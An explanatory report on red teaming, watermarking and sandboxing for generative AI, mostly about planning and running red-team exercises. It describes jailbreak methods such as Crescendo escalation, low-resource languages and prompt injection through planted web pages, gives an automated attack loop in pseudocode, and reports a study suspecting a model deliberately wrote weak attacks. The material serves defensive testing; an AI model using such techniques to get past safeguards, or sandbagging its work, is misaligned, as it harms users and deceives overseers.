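# Red teaming, watermarking and sandboxing as safety practices for generative AI

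## What the three practices are and which risks they address

Generative AI is software that learns patterns from existing text, images, sound or computer code and produces new material of the same kind. Developers use red teaming, watermarking and sandboxing to make such software safer. A red team attacks a system in an organised exercise to find out how it fails. A watermark is a signal in generated content that a matching detector can recognise. A sandbox is an isolated computing environment that limits what a program can read, change and contact. All three practices are older than generative AI, and each came from a different field.

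The example from here on is a company about to release an assistant that writes text, makes images and runs code for its users. The assistant is built on a generative model, a program whose behaviour comes from a vast number of numerical weights adjusted during training, rather than from rules an engineer could read. It answers a request for a poem directly, but to clean up a messy spreadsheet it writes a script, runs it, reads the error message and tries again. In the spreadsheet task it is working as an agent, which is a model that acts through tools over many steps.

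The company will also add safeguards to the model or product to prevent harmful use or behaviour. Examples include training the model to refuse certain requests and adding a filter that checks every answer before the user sees it. Bengio, Clare, Prunkl and colleagues (2026), in the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, list sandboxing among the controls on a system in use, and watermarks among the tools for tracking AI content after it is released. Red teaming finds weaknesses in the safeguards, but it prevents nothing until someone fixes them. Majumdar, Pendleton and Gupta (2025) argue in *Red Teaming AI Red Teaming* that the exercise is merely performative unless someone tracks the findings, fixes the problems and checks the fixes.

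### Red teaming

A red team starts from a threat model, which describes who might cause harm, what access and skill they have, and what they want to achieve. For the assistant, one threat model might be a bored teenager with a free account, and another a fraudster who plants text on a web page that the assistant will read. The team then plays that person. It often looks for a jailbreak, an input that makes the model produce what its safeguards are meant to prevent. Examples from Bengio and colleagues include a request in Morse code, a request in Swahili, and a question about hot-wiring a car that the user splits across two innocent-looking conversations. Many leading models now resist most of these tricks, but people keep finding new ones.

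Majumdar and colleagues trace the term "red teaming" to *Kriegsspiel*, a tabletop war game that a Prussian lieutenant, Georg Leopold von Reisswitz, and his son developed in the early nineteenth century, with blue pieces for Prussia and red for the enemy. The RAND Corporation kept the colours in its Cold War simulations for the US government, where red stood for the Soviet Union. In the 1980s the US National Security Agency began using red teams to test the security of classified computer systems, and in June 1997 it played the red team in Eligible Receiver, a Defense Department exercise that included mock cyberattacks. *The Malicious Use of Artificial Intelligence* (2018) proposed applying the method to AI. In 2023, less than a year after ChatGPT's release, the hacker conference DEF CON hosted what was then the largest AI red-teaming exercise.

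The meaning of red teaming shifted as the term was applied to generative AI. It still covers the security of the model, but *AI red-teaming is a sociotechnical problem* (2024) notes that it increasingly also means provoking a model into undesired or incorrect responses. Majumdar and colleagues think this usage leaves out too much. In their account, a red team should question a plan before anyone builds it, and should include lawyers, managers and subject experts as well as engineers. They have a point. People who send the assistant hostile prompts may well find a jailbreak, but they are less likely to ask why it needs access to a user's whole home folder.

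### Watermarking

A watermarking method is a pair of programs, called Embed and Detect in *Securing the Future of GenAI* (Christodorescu, Craven and colleagues, 2024). Embed takes the model, the user's prompt, a key and sometimes a short message to hide, and produces marked content. Detect takes content and a key, and returns 1 if it finds the mark and 0 otherwise. In a secret-key scheme, both programs use the same key, so the company must keep it private and only those it trusts can check for the mark. In a publicly verifiable scheme, the detection key is public, so anyone can check for the mark, but only the holder of the secret key can add it. The mark is a slight bias in word choice for text, or a faint pattern across the pixels for an image. Here, "watermark" means an invisible one unless it is described as "visible".

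Digital watermarks began as a copyright tool. The American company Digimarc released a watermarking plug-in for image-editing programs in 1996, and owners of pictures and recordings used such marks to trace copies of their work. Researchers have studied image and audio watermarks for several decades, but most work on text watermarks is recent.

A photographer who watermarks a picture benefits when people recognise the mark, but a generative AI company marks content that its users make, and a user who intends to deceive would rather the mark were gone. Watermarks can be easy to remove, even by accident. Christodorescu and colleagues point out that ordinary JPEG compression removes some image watermarks and paraphrasing removes some text watermarks. They conclude that no existing method holds up in all circumstances against a powerful adversary. A company can also attach provenance metadata,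 a signed record of how someone made and edited the file, but this is easy to lose too. Several governments want AI content labelled despite these weaknesses, and the European Union's AI Act requires it.

### Sandboxing

Sandboxing began as a way to contain faulty add-ons. In the early 1990s, the desktop publishing program Quark Xpress let customers buy extensions from other firms, and a bug in an extension could corrupt the program's data. In *Efficient Software-Based Fault Isolation*, Wahbe, Lucco and colleagues (1993) gave each distrusted module its own region of memory, in which all addresses begin with the same pattern of bits. Their tool inserted two instructions before every instruction that might write or jump somewhere unsafe. These overwrote the start of the address with the module's own pattern, so a stray write could land only in the module's own memory. They called this sandboxing,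 and it slowed the test programs by about 4% on average.

Their technique kept a bad address from affecting anything outside the sandbox, but did not detect it. A separate method in the same paper checked each address and could pinpoint the faulty instruction, but it needed more inserted code. This trade-off still matters because a sandbox can contain a program completely without anyone learning that the program tried something it should not have.

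Sandboxes spread to web browsers, Microsoft Word and Android phones, but researchers often used the term without defining it clearly. *A systematic analysis of the science of sandboxing* reviewed the proceedings of five leading conferences and found 101 candidate papers, of which 49 used the term and only 14 defined it clearly enough to classify. It defines a sandbox as an encapsulation mechanism that imposes a security policy on software. The paper uses "encapsulation" rather than "isolation" because sandboxed software usually has to interact with something outside to be useful, so a useful sandbox has openings, which the security policy controls.

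The survey also gives the best reason for sandboxing, which is that a fairly simple sandbox is easier to vet than the complicated software inside it. This reason is even stronger for the assistant, because nobody can inspect its weights and tell what code it will write.

### Five things that could go wrong

| What goes wrong | Red teaming | Watermarking | Sandboxing |
|---|---|---|---|
| The assistant gives dangerous advice | Finds requests that get it | No help | No help |
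| A web page hijacks the agent | Finds the weakness | No help | Limits the damage |
| A user passes off a deepfake as real | Tests the image filters and the mark | Helps others recognise it | No help |
| The assistant's code deletes files | Finds tasks that lead to it | No help | Protects files outside |
| Private data leaks | Finds some routes | No help | Closes some routes |

A sandbox does not block dangerous advice, because it is designed to let text reach the user. A watermark on instructions for making a poison would let a detector identify their source, but the instructions would be just as usable. Stopping such advice depends on refusal training and filtering, and red teaming shows how well those work.

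Agents are vulnerable to prompt injection, in which a model follows instructions hidden in material it reads. For example, a user might ask an assistant to summarize a web page containing a hidden instruction to send the user's files elsewhere. Bengio and colleagues collected the success rates that developers reported for such attacks, allowing ten attempts each, on major models released between May 2024 and August 2025. The rates fell over that period but stayed relatively high. A company therefore has to plan for some attacks to succeed, and the sandbox limits what a hijacked assistant can reach.

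A deepfake is generated or altered media that shows people saying or doing what they never said or did. In November 2023 a video aimed mainly at South Africans showed two presenters from the national broadcaster, and then Elon Musk, promoting an investment scheme. All of it was fake, as the broadcaster and both presenters announced. A watermark helps in a case like this only if the tool that made the video adds one, the mark survives editing, and somebody runs the detector. If the fraudster uses another firm's unmarked model, the three practices at the company in the example make no difference. A missing watermark is therefore no evidence that a picture is genuine. Fakes can also be made without AI. Christodorescu and colleagues reproduce a false portrait of the Civil War general Ulysses S. Grant that someone put together from three real photographs, perhaps around 1902.

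File deletion is the easiest risk for a sandbox to prevent, as long as the assistant doesn't need access to the user's files. An assistant asked to tidy a folder does need access, and a backup then protects the files better than any sandbox. Bengio and colleagues note more generally that sandboxing is not always possible when a system must act directly in the world.

The three practices address some data leaks but not others. A sandbox can restrict outbound network connections and so stop code from sending a customer list to a stranger's server, but it cannot stop the assistant from quoting the list in an answer to the wrong person. Preventing a dishonest employee from copying the company's chat logs requires ordinary information security, because neither a sandbox, a watermark, nor a red team that only sends prompts to the model addresses that risk.

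### Words with two meanings

Red teaming differs from benchmarking, though people often use the term for any safety test of a model. A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a standard way of scoring, which lets a buyer compare two assistants on equal terms. Once the questions get into the training data, however, scores rise without any real improvement. Red teamers watch how the assistant responds and adapt their next attempt, so what they find depends on who they are and how long they keep at it. Christodorescu and colleagues therefore consider it insufficient to say only that a model passed red teaming, and want standard benchmarks for the exercise and qualifications for the people who run it. Rerunning last year's jailbreaks against this year's model is sensible, but it is a benchmark, and a pass shows only that the old attacks no longer work. *Red-Teaming for Generative AI* (2024) also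 separates red teaming from penetration testing, in which security experts actively look for ways into a computer system. On that view, the red team's distinctive work is to model an adversary and map the weaknesses that adversary would care about.

"Watermark" can refer to a mark in content or to a mark that identifies a model. To mark a model, developers can train it to show some peculiar behaviour, or put a pattern into its weights, so that they can recognise a stolen or modified copy. Detecting this kind of mark requires examining or querying the model itself. The detector for a content mark instead takes a picture or a paragraph as input, even when the embedding step is built into the model's weights so that everything it generates is marked. Only marks in content matter for the deepfake.

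A regulatory sandbox is a legal arrangement in which regulators and companies try out new rules under controlled conditions. Christodorescu and colleagues recommend it as a way for regulation to keep pace with the technology. Unlike a technical sandbox, it does not stop a program from deleting a file. A company that tells customers its assistant "runs in a sandbox" should mean the technical kind.

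### False positives and false negatives

Red teaming and watermarking both depend on yes-or-no classification. In a red-team exercise, a person or another model judges whether each attack succeeded. In watermarking, a detector tests whether a text or image carries the mark. Both can produce false positives and false negatives.

| | Attack succeeded, or content is marked | Attack failed, or content is unmarked |
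|---|---|---|
| **Judge or detector flags it** | Correct | False positive |
| **Judge or detector does not flag it** | False negative | Correct |

The false positive rate is the share of harmless or unmarked items that the judge or detector wrongly flags. When these items are numerous, even a small rate can produce more wrong flags than correct ones. Suppose a red team makes 1,000 attempts on the assistant and 20 succeed. The judge correctly flags 16 of the 20, but its false positive rate is 5%, so it also flags 49 of the 980 failures. The team then reports 65 successes, an attack success rate of 6.5% instead of the true 2%, and its list omits four working attacks.

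Most judges and detectors have an adjustable threshold. A stricter threshold produces fewer false positives but misses more real cases. Where to set it depends on who bears the consequences of a mistake. A red team can tolerate false positives because a person can reread 65 transcripts in an afternoon, but a school that checks essays for the assistant's watermark cannot, because each one means wrongly suspecting a student. Researchers often test watermarks at a false positive rate of 1%, and Christodorescu and colleagues warn that reliability drops significantly when false positives are held to that rate, even against simple, low-effort attempts at removal. At 1%, a detector still flags about nine of every 900 essays that students wrote themselves.

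## Planning a red-team exercise

A company determines much of what a red-team exercise can find when it plans the exercise. It chooses whom the testers will imitate, which harms they will look for, what they may access and how long they have. The best-known official definition of red teaming doesn't specify any of these. It comes from President Biden's October 2023 executive order on AI, which President Trump revoked in January 2025. *Red-Teaming for Generative AI* quotes the order as defining red teaming as "a structured testing effort to find flaws and vulnerabilities in an AI system", often carried out under controlled conditions and together with the developers.

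Ofcom's *Red Teaming for GenAI Harms* (2024), a discussion paper from the UK's communications and online safety regulator, divides an exercise into four stages. The company assembles a team and sets objectives, the team writes attacks and enters them, the team analyses the outputs, and the company acts on the findings and perhaps publishes them. The company makes most of the choices in the first stage, though some, such as who may block a release, don't matter until the last.

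### What the law requires

Since 2 August 2025, *Article 55* of the EU's AI Act has required providers of "general-purpose AI models with systemic risk" to evaluate those models, including by "conducting and documenting adversarial testing". The European Commission describes this group as the small number of providers of the most advanced models. *Recital 114* of the Act, which helps courts interpret the law but imposes no duty itself, adds that evaluation should happen in particular before a model first goes on the market, and that testers may be internal or independent.

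A provider can show compliance by following the *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models*, whose safety chapter Samwald, Bengio and colleagues (2025) drafted. According to the wiki article *General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*, signatories commit to red teaming and independent external evaluation, with an exemption for a model they can show to be "similarly safe" to another. A provider that does not follow the code must show the Commission another adequate means of compliance.

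The duty applies to the model's provider. A company that builds its assistant on a licensed model would not normally have it, and would red team because its customers expect it to or because it wants to find the faults first. Britain's Online Safety Act 2023 requires the platforms and search services it covers to assess the risks of their generative features. In its paper, Ofcom suggests red teaming to help with this, but does not require it.

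### Whom to imitate and what to look for

*Lessons From Red Teaming 100 Generative AI Products* (Bullwinkel, Minnich and colleagues, 2025) describes how Microsoft's AI red team plans its work. Between 2021 and October 2024, the team ran more than 80 operations on more than 100 products. For each operation, it records the system, the actor it imitates, the steps of the attack, the weakness that lets the attack work, and the impact. If the system is an assistant that summarises email, for example, the actor could be a scammer who emails the user a prompt injection. The weakness is that language models struggle to tell their operator's instructions from the text they read. The impact is a malicious link in the summary, which might steal data or install malware.

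The first of the paper's eight lessons is to fill in that list from the end. A team that starts from a possible harm and works back to the ways of causing it is more likely to find something that matters than one that starts from a favourite attack technique. The harm depends on where people use the system, since the same model might help with short stories in one product and summarise patient records in another. It also depends on what the model can do. Testing a small model with instructions in base64, a way of encoding data as text, wastes time if the model cannot decode them.

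The actor need not mean any harm. In one Microsoft operation, the actor was an ordinary user of an image generator. The team wrote prompts that described people in everyday situations without giving their gender, such as a secretary standing and talking to a seated boss in a conference room. They sent each prompt 50 times, because the generator produces a different picture each time, and labelled the gender of the people in the pictures by hand. They recorded the weakness as bias in the model. Bullwinkel and colleagues think harmful output is probably worse when it reaches an innocent user than when an attacker had to work for it. A user who asks the company's assistant to tidy a folder and loses the family photographs belongs in the threat model, along with the fraudster.

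Ofcom distinguishes open-ended objectives, where testers look for any kind of harm, from targeted ones. An open-ended exercise can uncover harms that nobody had listed, and Microsoft keeps red teaming separate from benchmarking for the same reason. In practice, open-ended exercises often disappoint. *Red-Teaming for Generative AI*, a 2024 review that asked whether the practice is "security theater", examined six exercises at AI companies and at DEF CON, 104 research papers, and the public comments sent to a US standards agency. Broad threat models were more common among the six exercises. Developers hoped they would produce variety, but some testers with little time kept returning to one kind of harm because it was easy to produce.

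The papers were also biased towards harms whose definition people dispute, such as hate speech. Of the 104, 69 dealt only with these, and 19 dealt only with harms that nobody would accept in any context, such as leaks of private data. Teams can also adopt someone else's list of harms without noticing. *Red Teaming LLMs as Socio-Technical Practice* (Alvarado Garcia, Wan and colleagues, 2026) reports interviews with 22 people in eight countries who build or reuse collections of attack prompts. Ten reused existing collections, and they usually inherited the original authors' idea of what counts as harmful along with the prompts. One found that a popular collection with more than 100 harmful actions mostly reworded the same few.

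The law also limits what a red team can test. Under UK law as Ofcom described it in 2024, making or possessing child sexual abuse material is a crime even for a tester. Ofcom relays a suggestion from the child-safety organisation Thorn to test separately whether a model will produce pornography and whether it will depict children. A model that does both could presumably combine them. A company should take legal advice before trying even this.

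### The model or the whole product

Testing the model alone is simpler, and one result can apply to every product that uses the model, but it misses many problems. CSET (2025), a policy research centre at Georgetown University, reported after its December 2024 workshop on AI testing that most exercises still test a model in isolation, even though many of the harms that worry people arise in the larger system around it.

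Microsoft's red team found a flaw in a generative AI video-processing product that no amount of prompting the model would have revealed. The team scanned the services behind the product and found an outdated copy of FFmpeg, a common program for handling video. The old version was open to server-side request forgery, a well-known kind of flaw that lets an outsider make a server send requests on the outsider's behalf. The testers uploaded a malicious playlist file and checked the replies for details of internal resources. A real attacker could have gone on to reach internal systems and gain higher privileges. The product's engineers fixed the flaw with ordinary security work, updating FFmpeg and moving it into an isolated environment with no network access.

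Another operation involved a system more like the company's assistant. The testers used prompts in a less common language to learn the names of internal functions. They then planted instructions that led the model to write a script calling those functions, and ran the script to extract private user data. Each step used a different part of the product. A company that releases an assistant should therefore test it as users will get it, with its filters, file access and browser. The company can leave questions about the model on its own to the model's developer if the developer shares its results, though Ofcom notes that developers often do not.

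Planners also choose how much access to give testers. An ordinary account gives testers what a real attacker would have, so a successful attack through it is hard to dismiss. More access saves time because testers who can read the logs learn why an attempt failed. CSET suggests also testing a version without safeguards so the company can see how much difference they make. Access to the weights, the most expensive form, lets testers compute attacks mathematically. Bullwinkel and colleagues found that simple handmade attacks often work as well or better, and they recommend trying those first because real attackers do.

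### Who attacks

A company's own staff know the product and can start red teaming quickly. The 2024 review warns that they also have an interest in the product's release and may never recommend stopping it, while outsiders willing to do so usually lack the power to stop it. The review favours mixed teams with some way of holding the company to their advice.

Hired experts are most useful where a lay tester could not tell a dangerous answer from a nonsensical one. Microsoft uses language models to judge simple matters such as whether a reply contains hate speech, but found them less reliable in medicine, cybersecurity and weapons, and brought in specialists. Language and culture also require expertise. The safety company ActiveFence had native speakers write or translate its attacks in seven languages. Its Bengali prompts used a particular nationalist movement's phrases, which an English speaker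 with a dictionary would not have known.

Such collaboration seems rare among researchers. None of the 22 people whom Alvarado Garcia and colleagues interviewed had worked with experts from outside computer science on red teaming, and 19 studied only single prompts and replies, although several said longer conversations expose more. Fifteen of the 22 were doctoral students and only three came from industry, so these figures describe the people who make public attack collections better than company red teams, though they still matter to a company that downloads such a collection.

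A crowd of outside testers adds people and unusual ideas to a red-team exercise. Snap, the company behind Snapchat, paid hackers a bounty for each flaw they found in its image features, and one of its safety staff was surprised how many got past the filters with persistence and little knowledge of AI. Public events are open to anyone, and CSET argues that they widen the range of testers, build expertise and give ordinary users one of their few ways to tell developers how a model behaves.

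Critics doubt how much the public can achieve on these terms. At DEF CON in 2023, participants reached the models only through an interface and did a single timed task. Tasks in the crowd exercises that the 2024 review examined took roughly 30 to 50 minutes, so attacks that take longer to build may have gone untested. In *Red-Teaming in the Public Interest*, which draws on 26 interviews and observations of three public events, Singh, Blili-Hamelin and colleagues raise the more basic question of whether companies treat the public as people to protect or as a resource to use. Participants may only criticise a finished system, and have no say in what the company builds. Singh and colleagues still value the events as public education. For the company with the assistant, an open event shortly before launch would be a poor test of the fraudster's attack. A few conversations at the design stage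 with people hurt by fake images would cost less and could still change the product.

### What to tell the attackers

The written brief affects what a red team finds, even when the team and the target stay the same. In *On the Framing Effect of AI Red-Teaming Instructions*, Feffer, Qian and colleagues (2026) first reviewed 228 earlier exercises and methods, 38 of them with human attackers, and found that their instructions differed along thirteen dimensions, such as length and the use of examples. They then ran a simulation using five briefs that real organisations had written for human red teamers. A language model rewrote each one for three kinds of harm at three levels of detail, giving 45 briefs. For physical harm, the broadest level named only "physical harm", the middle one named loss of life, and the narrowest also named instructions for making the poison ricin. An attacking model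 produced 100 attacks from each brief and sent them to five target models, and another model judged the replies. Of the 22,500 attacks, 20,812 gave usable results.

| Feature of the brief | Attack success rate |
|---|---|
| Broad, medium or narrow harm | 18.3%, 16.1%, 17.3% |
| Short, medium or long text | 18.0%, 14.9%, 19.2% |
| With or without examples | 21.7%, 14.4% |
| With or without definitions of harm | 15.1%, 18.7% |

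The effect of a brief differed by kind of harm, which the averages don't show. On one well-guarded model, the broad brief for physical harm succeeded 13.9% of the time and the narrow one 5.3%, probably because an explicit request for poison triggers a refusal. For psychological harm, the narrow brief did best. Overall, changing the kind of harm in the brief shifted the odds of success by a factor of about 1.24, and changing the target model by about 1.31. A report that a model did well therefore means little unless the company also says what it asked the testers to do.

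No people took part in the simulation. The findings on examples and definitions are also weaker than those on the breadth of the harm, because they come from comparing five original briefs that differed in other ways too. Feffer and colleagues suggest that a formal definition may make the attacking model itself refuse, which would not happen with a human tester. The study is a good reason to give different testers different briefs, but it hardly justifies leaving out the definition, since Ofcom advises companies to define each harm clearly and the judge needs the definition in any case.

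### Time and money

Ofcom worked out the cost of a first exercise for a fictional social media service, used mostly by children, that wants to add a chatbot. The exercise tests for one harm, content that promotes eating disorders. The team has an AI specialist, a specialist in the harm and ten technologists. They write some prompts by hand, use a language model to turn these into 10,000, and sort the replies with automatic classifiers. In Ofcom's scenario, the chatbot proves weaker on images than on text, and the service delays its launch until new filters are in place.

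| Task | Person-days |
|---|---|
| Assembling the team | 10 |
| Setting objectives and scope | 12 |
| Developing scenarios | 21 |
| Running the attacks | 55 |
| Analysing the results | 30 |
| Writing the report | 15 |
| **Total** | **143** |

The attacks take well under half of the time, so a company that budgets only for them will be left with unread transcripts. The total excludes computing costs, which Ofcom expects to be minor for most services, and the cost of fixing the problems the team finds, which may be significant.

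Large developers have published little about what red teaming costs them. According to Ofcom, Meta used 350 red teamers on its Llama 2 model. OpenAI had 50 experts spend 10 to 40 hours each on GPT-4 at about $100 an hour, which puts their fees between $50,000 and $200,000. Anthropic paid 324 crowdworkers $15 to $20 an hour and took eight months to collect nearly 40,000 attacks. These exercises date from 2022 and 2023, and automation has since made it cheaper to run many attacks. Microsoft's free tool, PyRIT, generates variations of a prompt, runs attacks and scores the replies. Bullwinkel and colleagues still recommend that people choose the risks to test and judge the difficult answers.

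With more time, testers can attempt more difficult attacks, but they miss things when they are tired. One of Ofcom's interviewees said reviewers often reach saturation after about 20 hours of looking at content. Ofcom also recommends a new exercise after every major change to a model, so a company should keep some of its budget for later rounds.

### When to stop and whom to tell

A red team cannot plan to keep testing until it stops finding faults. The last of Microsoft's lessons is that securing an AI system is never complete, and that a realistic goal is to make an attack cost more than the attacker would gain. Microsoft pursued this goal with its Phi-3 models by alternating rounds of attacks and fixes. Each round needs an end date and rules for stopping early, for instance if testers reach a real customer's data or find the material too distressing to continue.

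The company should write a separate rule for the release decision before it sees any results. Ofcom recommends setting a threshold above which a model counts as unsafe, and keeping the option to cancel the launch. All six exercises in the 2024 review found problematic behaviour, and none led to a decision against release. That does not prove any release was wrong, since the developers made or proposed fixes. But the reviewers often could not tell whether the fixes were sufficient, which is the best support for their charge of theatre. They also found that in every case red teaming exposed harmful behaviour that more systematic tests seemed to have missed, so their complaint is mainly about what companies do with the results.

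At Microsoft, the red team only finds the risks, and the product teams have the resources to fix them. This arrangement keeps the testers from assessing their own work, but a finding can go unfixed for months if nobody is responsible for it. The 2024 review recommends that companies specify who will make each fix and how they will check that it works. It also recommends that every report cover at least the resources used, how well the exercise met its stated goals, the fixes, and any other tests of the same system. Publishing the attacks themselves is harder to justify while they still work.

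Outside testers also need a way to take part. Ofcom found that some developers ban independent red teaming and may suspend the accounts of people who try it. Researchers who discovered a way to make ChatGPT reveal its training data told OpenAI and published 90 days later, and OpenAI changed the product only after publication. Written permission to test and a monitored address for reports would be an easy improvement.

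### A plan for the assistant

Suppose the company licenses its model from a larger developer and plans to launch in ten weeks. Its red-team plan might fit on a page.

| Decision | Plan |
|---|---|
| System | The whole product as users will get it: model, filters, browser, file access and code sandbox |
| Actors | A fraudster who plants text on a web page; a teenager with a free account; an ordinary user tidying a folder |
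| Harms in scope | Private files leave the user's folder; fake sexual images of real people; loss of files the user wanted |
| Out of scope | Weapons advice, for which the company will ask the model's developer for results; languages other than English and Spanish |
| Access | Ordinary accounts for everyone; two testers also get logs and a copy without filters, holding invented data only |
| Team | Four staff, a fraud specialist, a specialist in image abuse and two outside testers who grew up speaking Spanish |
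| Brief | The same definitions of harm for everyone; half the testers also get worked examples |
| Time | 140 person-days over eight weeks: 20 for planning, 64 for attacks, 24 for judging, 8 for the report, 24 for retests |
| Care and law | Only photographs of adult colleagues who agreed in writing; nobody reviews abusive images for more than 15 hours |
| Breaking off | Testers pause at once if they reach real customer data or material that is illegal to hold |
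| Release rule | No launch while any known attack gets a file out or makes the assistant delete files without asking, or while more than 1% of image attempts succeed |
| Reporting | Serious findings reach the engineer on duty within the hour; each finding gets an owner and a date; the head of security can block the launch; flaws in the model go to its developer |

The main weakness of this plan is its breadth. It costs about as much as Ofcom's example but covers three harms instead of one, so it will test each less thoroughly. If the company had to cut something, it could drop the image tests and launch without image generation. The file tests should stay, because a hijacked assistant could do damage before the user notices.

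## Running the attacks and retesting after fixes

A red team can write its attacks by hand or generate them with a program. Starting by hand makes sense because someone who understands the product can often find a first weakness in an afternoon. A program can then try thousands of variations on it.

### Probing by hand

An expert begins with a guess about why a safeguard might fail. *Redefining AI Red Teaming in the Agentic Era* (Dheekonda, Pearce and Landers, 2026) cites two explanations that researchers proposed in 2023. The first is that a model is trained both to do what the user asks and to refuse harmful requests, and these aims can conflict. An attacker using this explanation looks for a framing, such as a role-play, that makes the model more inclined to do what the user asks. The second is that safety training doesn't cover everything the model can do. Most of it is in English and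 in ordinary formatting, so the model may refuse a request in English but answer it in a less common language.

Suppose a tester on the company's red team plays the fraudster who plants text on a web page. The tester guesses that the assistant will follow a planted instruction if it looks like a necessary step in the user's own task. The tester builds a fake shop page containing such an instruction and asks the assistant to compare prices. The assistant does so, but also warns the user about an odd note on the page. It evidently read the instruction and distinguished it from the user's request, so the tester now changes one thing at a time: where the note appears, who it seems to come from, and how closely the requested action resembles the user's task. Changing everything at once might lead to a successful attack sooner, but the tester wouldn't know which change caused it.

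When the attacker is the user, they can vary the attack over several turns of one conversation. In a technique called Crescendo, the tester starts with innocent questions about a subject and asks for slightly more each time, relying on the model's tendency to stay consistent with what it has already written. If the model refuses, the tester returns to the last question it answered and asks for a smaller increase. One contestant told Gray Swan, which runs public red-teaming contests, that jailbreaks work much more easily with a very long prompt or conversation. The contestant's example was 4,225 words long, and another AI model had written it on request.

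A finding is useful only if someone else can repeat it. The tester's record might look like this.

| Field | Example entry |
|---|---|
| Goal | Make the assistant send a file from the user's folder to an outside address |
| Guess | It obeys planted text that looks like a required step |
| Version | Product build, model version, filter settings, date |
| Starting state | The user's request, the files in the folder, anything in the assistant's memory |
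| Attack | Full text of the planted page and every turn of the conversation |
| Outcome | Every action the assistant took, and the answer the user saw |
| Repeats | 7 successes in 20 fresh runs |
| Nearest failure | Same text in the page footer: 0 successes in 20 |

The row for repeats is there because models choose their words partly at random. *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) reports that many attacks that had already succeeded failed when rerun on the same model. An engineer who tries the tester's page once and sees nothing happen could therefore wrongly close the case. The nearest failure helps the engineer work out what the attack depends on.

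Large collections of handmade attacks can also serve people outside the team. In *Red Teaming Language Models to Reduce Harms*, Ganguli, Lovitt and colleagues (2022) published the attacks that Anthropic's crowdworkers wrote, along with the workers' instructions. The paper reports that models trained on human feedback became harder to attack as they grew larger, while the other types tested did not.

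### The automated loop

In *Red Teaming Language Models with Language Models*, Perez, Huang and colleagues (2022) used one model to attack another. They gave a language model the opening of a list of questions to ask someone and let it continue until they had half a million different questions, none of them written by hand. A chatbot answered them all, and a smaller model trained to recognise offensive language flagged 18,444 of the answers, or 3.7%.

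Perez and colleagues then tried to make the questions more effective. They trained their strongest attacker with reinforcement learning, which makes a model more likely to repeat whatever earned it a reward. The attacker was rewarded when the chatbot gave an offensive answer, and after training, its questions drew one more than 40% of the time. But the questions had little variety. Asking what the chatbot would do if it were invisible worked well, and 78% of the questions contained the word "invisible".

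Most later systems also revise each individual attack in response to what the target just did. In outline, the loop is short:

```
attack = first attempt at the goal
history = empty

repeat at most K times:
    reset the test environment
    record = run the target on the attack
    score = judge(goal, record)
    if score counts as a success:
        save the attack and the record, and stop
    reason = explain why the attack failed
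    add attack, score and reason to history
    attack = attacker model's next proposal, given goal and history

report: no success within K attempts
```

The attacker model needs to be one that will write attacks, and many well-guarded models refuse. The reset between attempts matters because a file or memory left over from one can determine the result of the next. The judge may return yes or no, but a graded score guides the search better because it shows which of two failed attacks came closer. The judge also makes mistakes, and an attacker optimizing for a high score may learn to fool the judge instead of the target. A well-known variant, Tree of Attacks with Pruning, follows several lines of attack at once and drops the weakest. If the loop ends without a success, the team knows only that this attacker failed within K attempts, and a larger K or a better attacker might still succeed.

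Automated attackers have improved a good deal since 2022. *AutoPI* (2026) lists several trained with reinforcement learning specifically for prompt injection, and one, GPT-Red, trained through self-play. Most are designed for a high success rate. *AutoPI* also makes variety of techniques a goal and reports it, which addresses the problem that the word "invisible" exposed.

### From weeks to hours

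Until recently, someone had to write code to connect the attacker, target and judge. Dheekonda and colleagues at the security company Dreadnode use an agent to do this. The tester types a goal in ordinary language. The agent chooses from more than 45 attack methods, more than 450 ways of rewording or disguising a request, and more than 130 scoring methods, then writes a script, runs it and sorts the results by severity. The researchers claim this cuts the work from weeks to hours.

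In their case study, Dheekonda and colleagues used an agent to test Llama Scout, an open model from Meta, on 68 harmful or discriminatory goals. The agent used three attack methods, including Crescendo and Tree of Attacks with Pruning, and five disguise settings, including no disguise. It ran 674 attacks with 7,727 trials in about three hours, and the tester wrote no code. They reported a success rate of 85%, but their table lists only 401 of the 674 attacks as full jailbreaks, which is 59.5%, or 62.5% with the 20 partial ones. The lower figures are safer to quote. One model, Kimi K2, both wrote the attacks and judged them, so its weaknesses could affect both steps.

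The time saved on setting up attacks is believable, but Dheekonda and colleagues acknowledge that they did not compare the agent's choices with an expert's, so their work does not show whether it tests as well as an expert. Llama Scout was also an easy target, since undisguised attacks succeeded 80% of the time by the platform's count. The researchers expect a full assessment to take days. Someone must still decide what to test and read the findings, and in Ofcom's costing, running the attacks took well under half of the person-days.

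### Who should explain a failed attack

In the loop above, one step explains why an attack failed and another writes the next one. Kang, Rawls and colleagues (2026) tested whether the target itself should do either job in *The Target Agent Is Its Own Best Critic but a Poor Proposer*. They attacked agents that handled telecoms, office workflows, customer records and code, and within each comparison they used the same underlying model for every role.

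| Who explains the failure | Who writes the next attack | Attack success rate |
|---|---|---|
| A separate session | A separate session | 57.3% |
| The target's own session | A separate session | 63.2% |
| The target's own session | The target's own session | 46.2% |

The target's session works well as a critic because it still contains the instructions, tool results and reasoning that led to the failure. An outside critic works from a transcript, in which a refusal and a broken tool can look alike. When Kang and colleagues removed the reasoning from the session, the success rate of later attacks fell by 6 to 17 percentage points.

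The same session is a poor attacker, partly because it refuses. The share of tasks with a refusal rose from 13.9% to 47.8% when the target had to write the attack. But one version of GPT-5.1 refused on only 3.6% of tasks, and its success rate on direct attacks still fell from 85.5% to 60.6%. Kang and colleagues suspect that it deliberately wrote weak attacks, but they add that behaviour alone cannot establish a motive.

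In a smaller test on GPT-5.5, the best arrangement in all four settings was again to have the target explain its refusals and a separate session do the rewriting. The order of the other two arrangements reversed in three of the four settings, where using the target's session for both jobs beat using two separate sessions by up to about five percentage points. The 63.2% figure is a poor guide to other systems because it depends on the number of attempts per task, which the main text leaves to supplementary material. The detailed results also need checking, since the appendix prints identical direct-attack figures for telecoms and workflow tasks. The practical lesson for the company is to let the assistant explain its refusals to the testers and to give the rewriting to a different session. A team that uses the assistant's own model as the attacker could easily conclude that the target is robust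 when the attacker is just reluctant to attack it.

### People and programs

The evidence is mixed on whether people or programs are better at attacking. Dheekonda and colleagues cite an earlier study, co-written by two of them, of 214,271 attempts on 30 challenges. Automated approaches succeeded 69.5% of the time and manual ones 47.6%. *The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, 2025) reports the opposite for a selected set of defended systems, where an automated search broke 69% of the cases and human contestants broke all of them.

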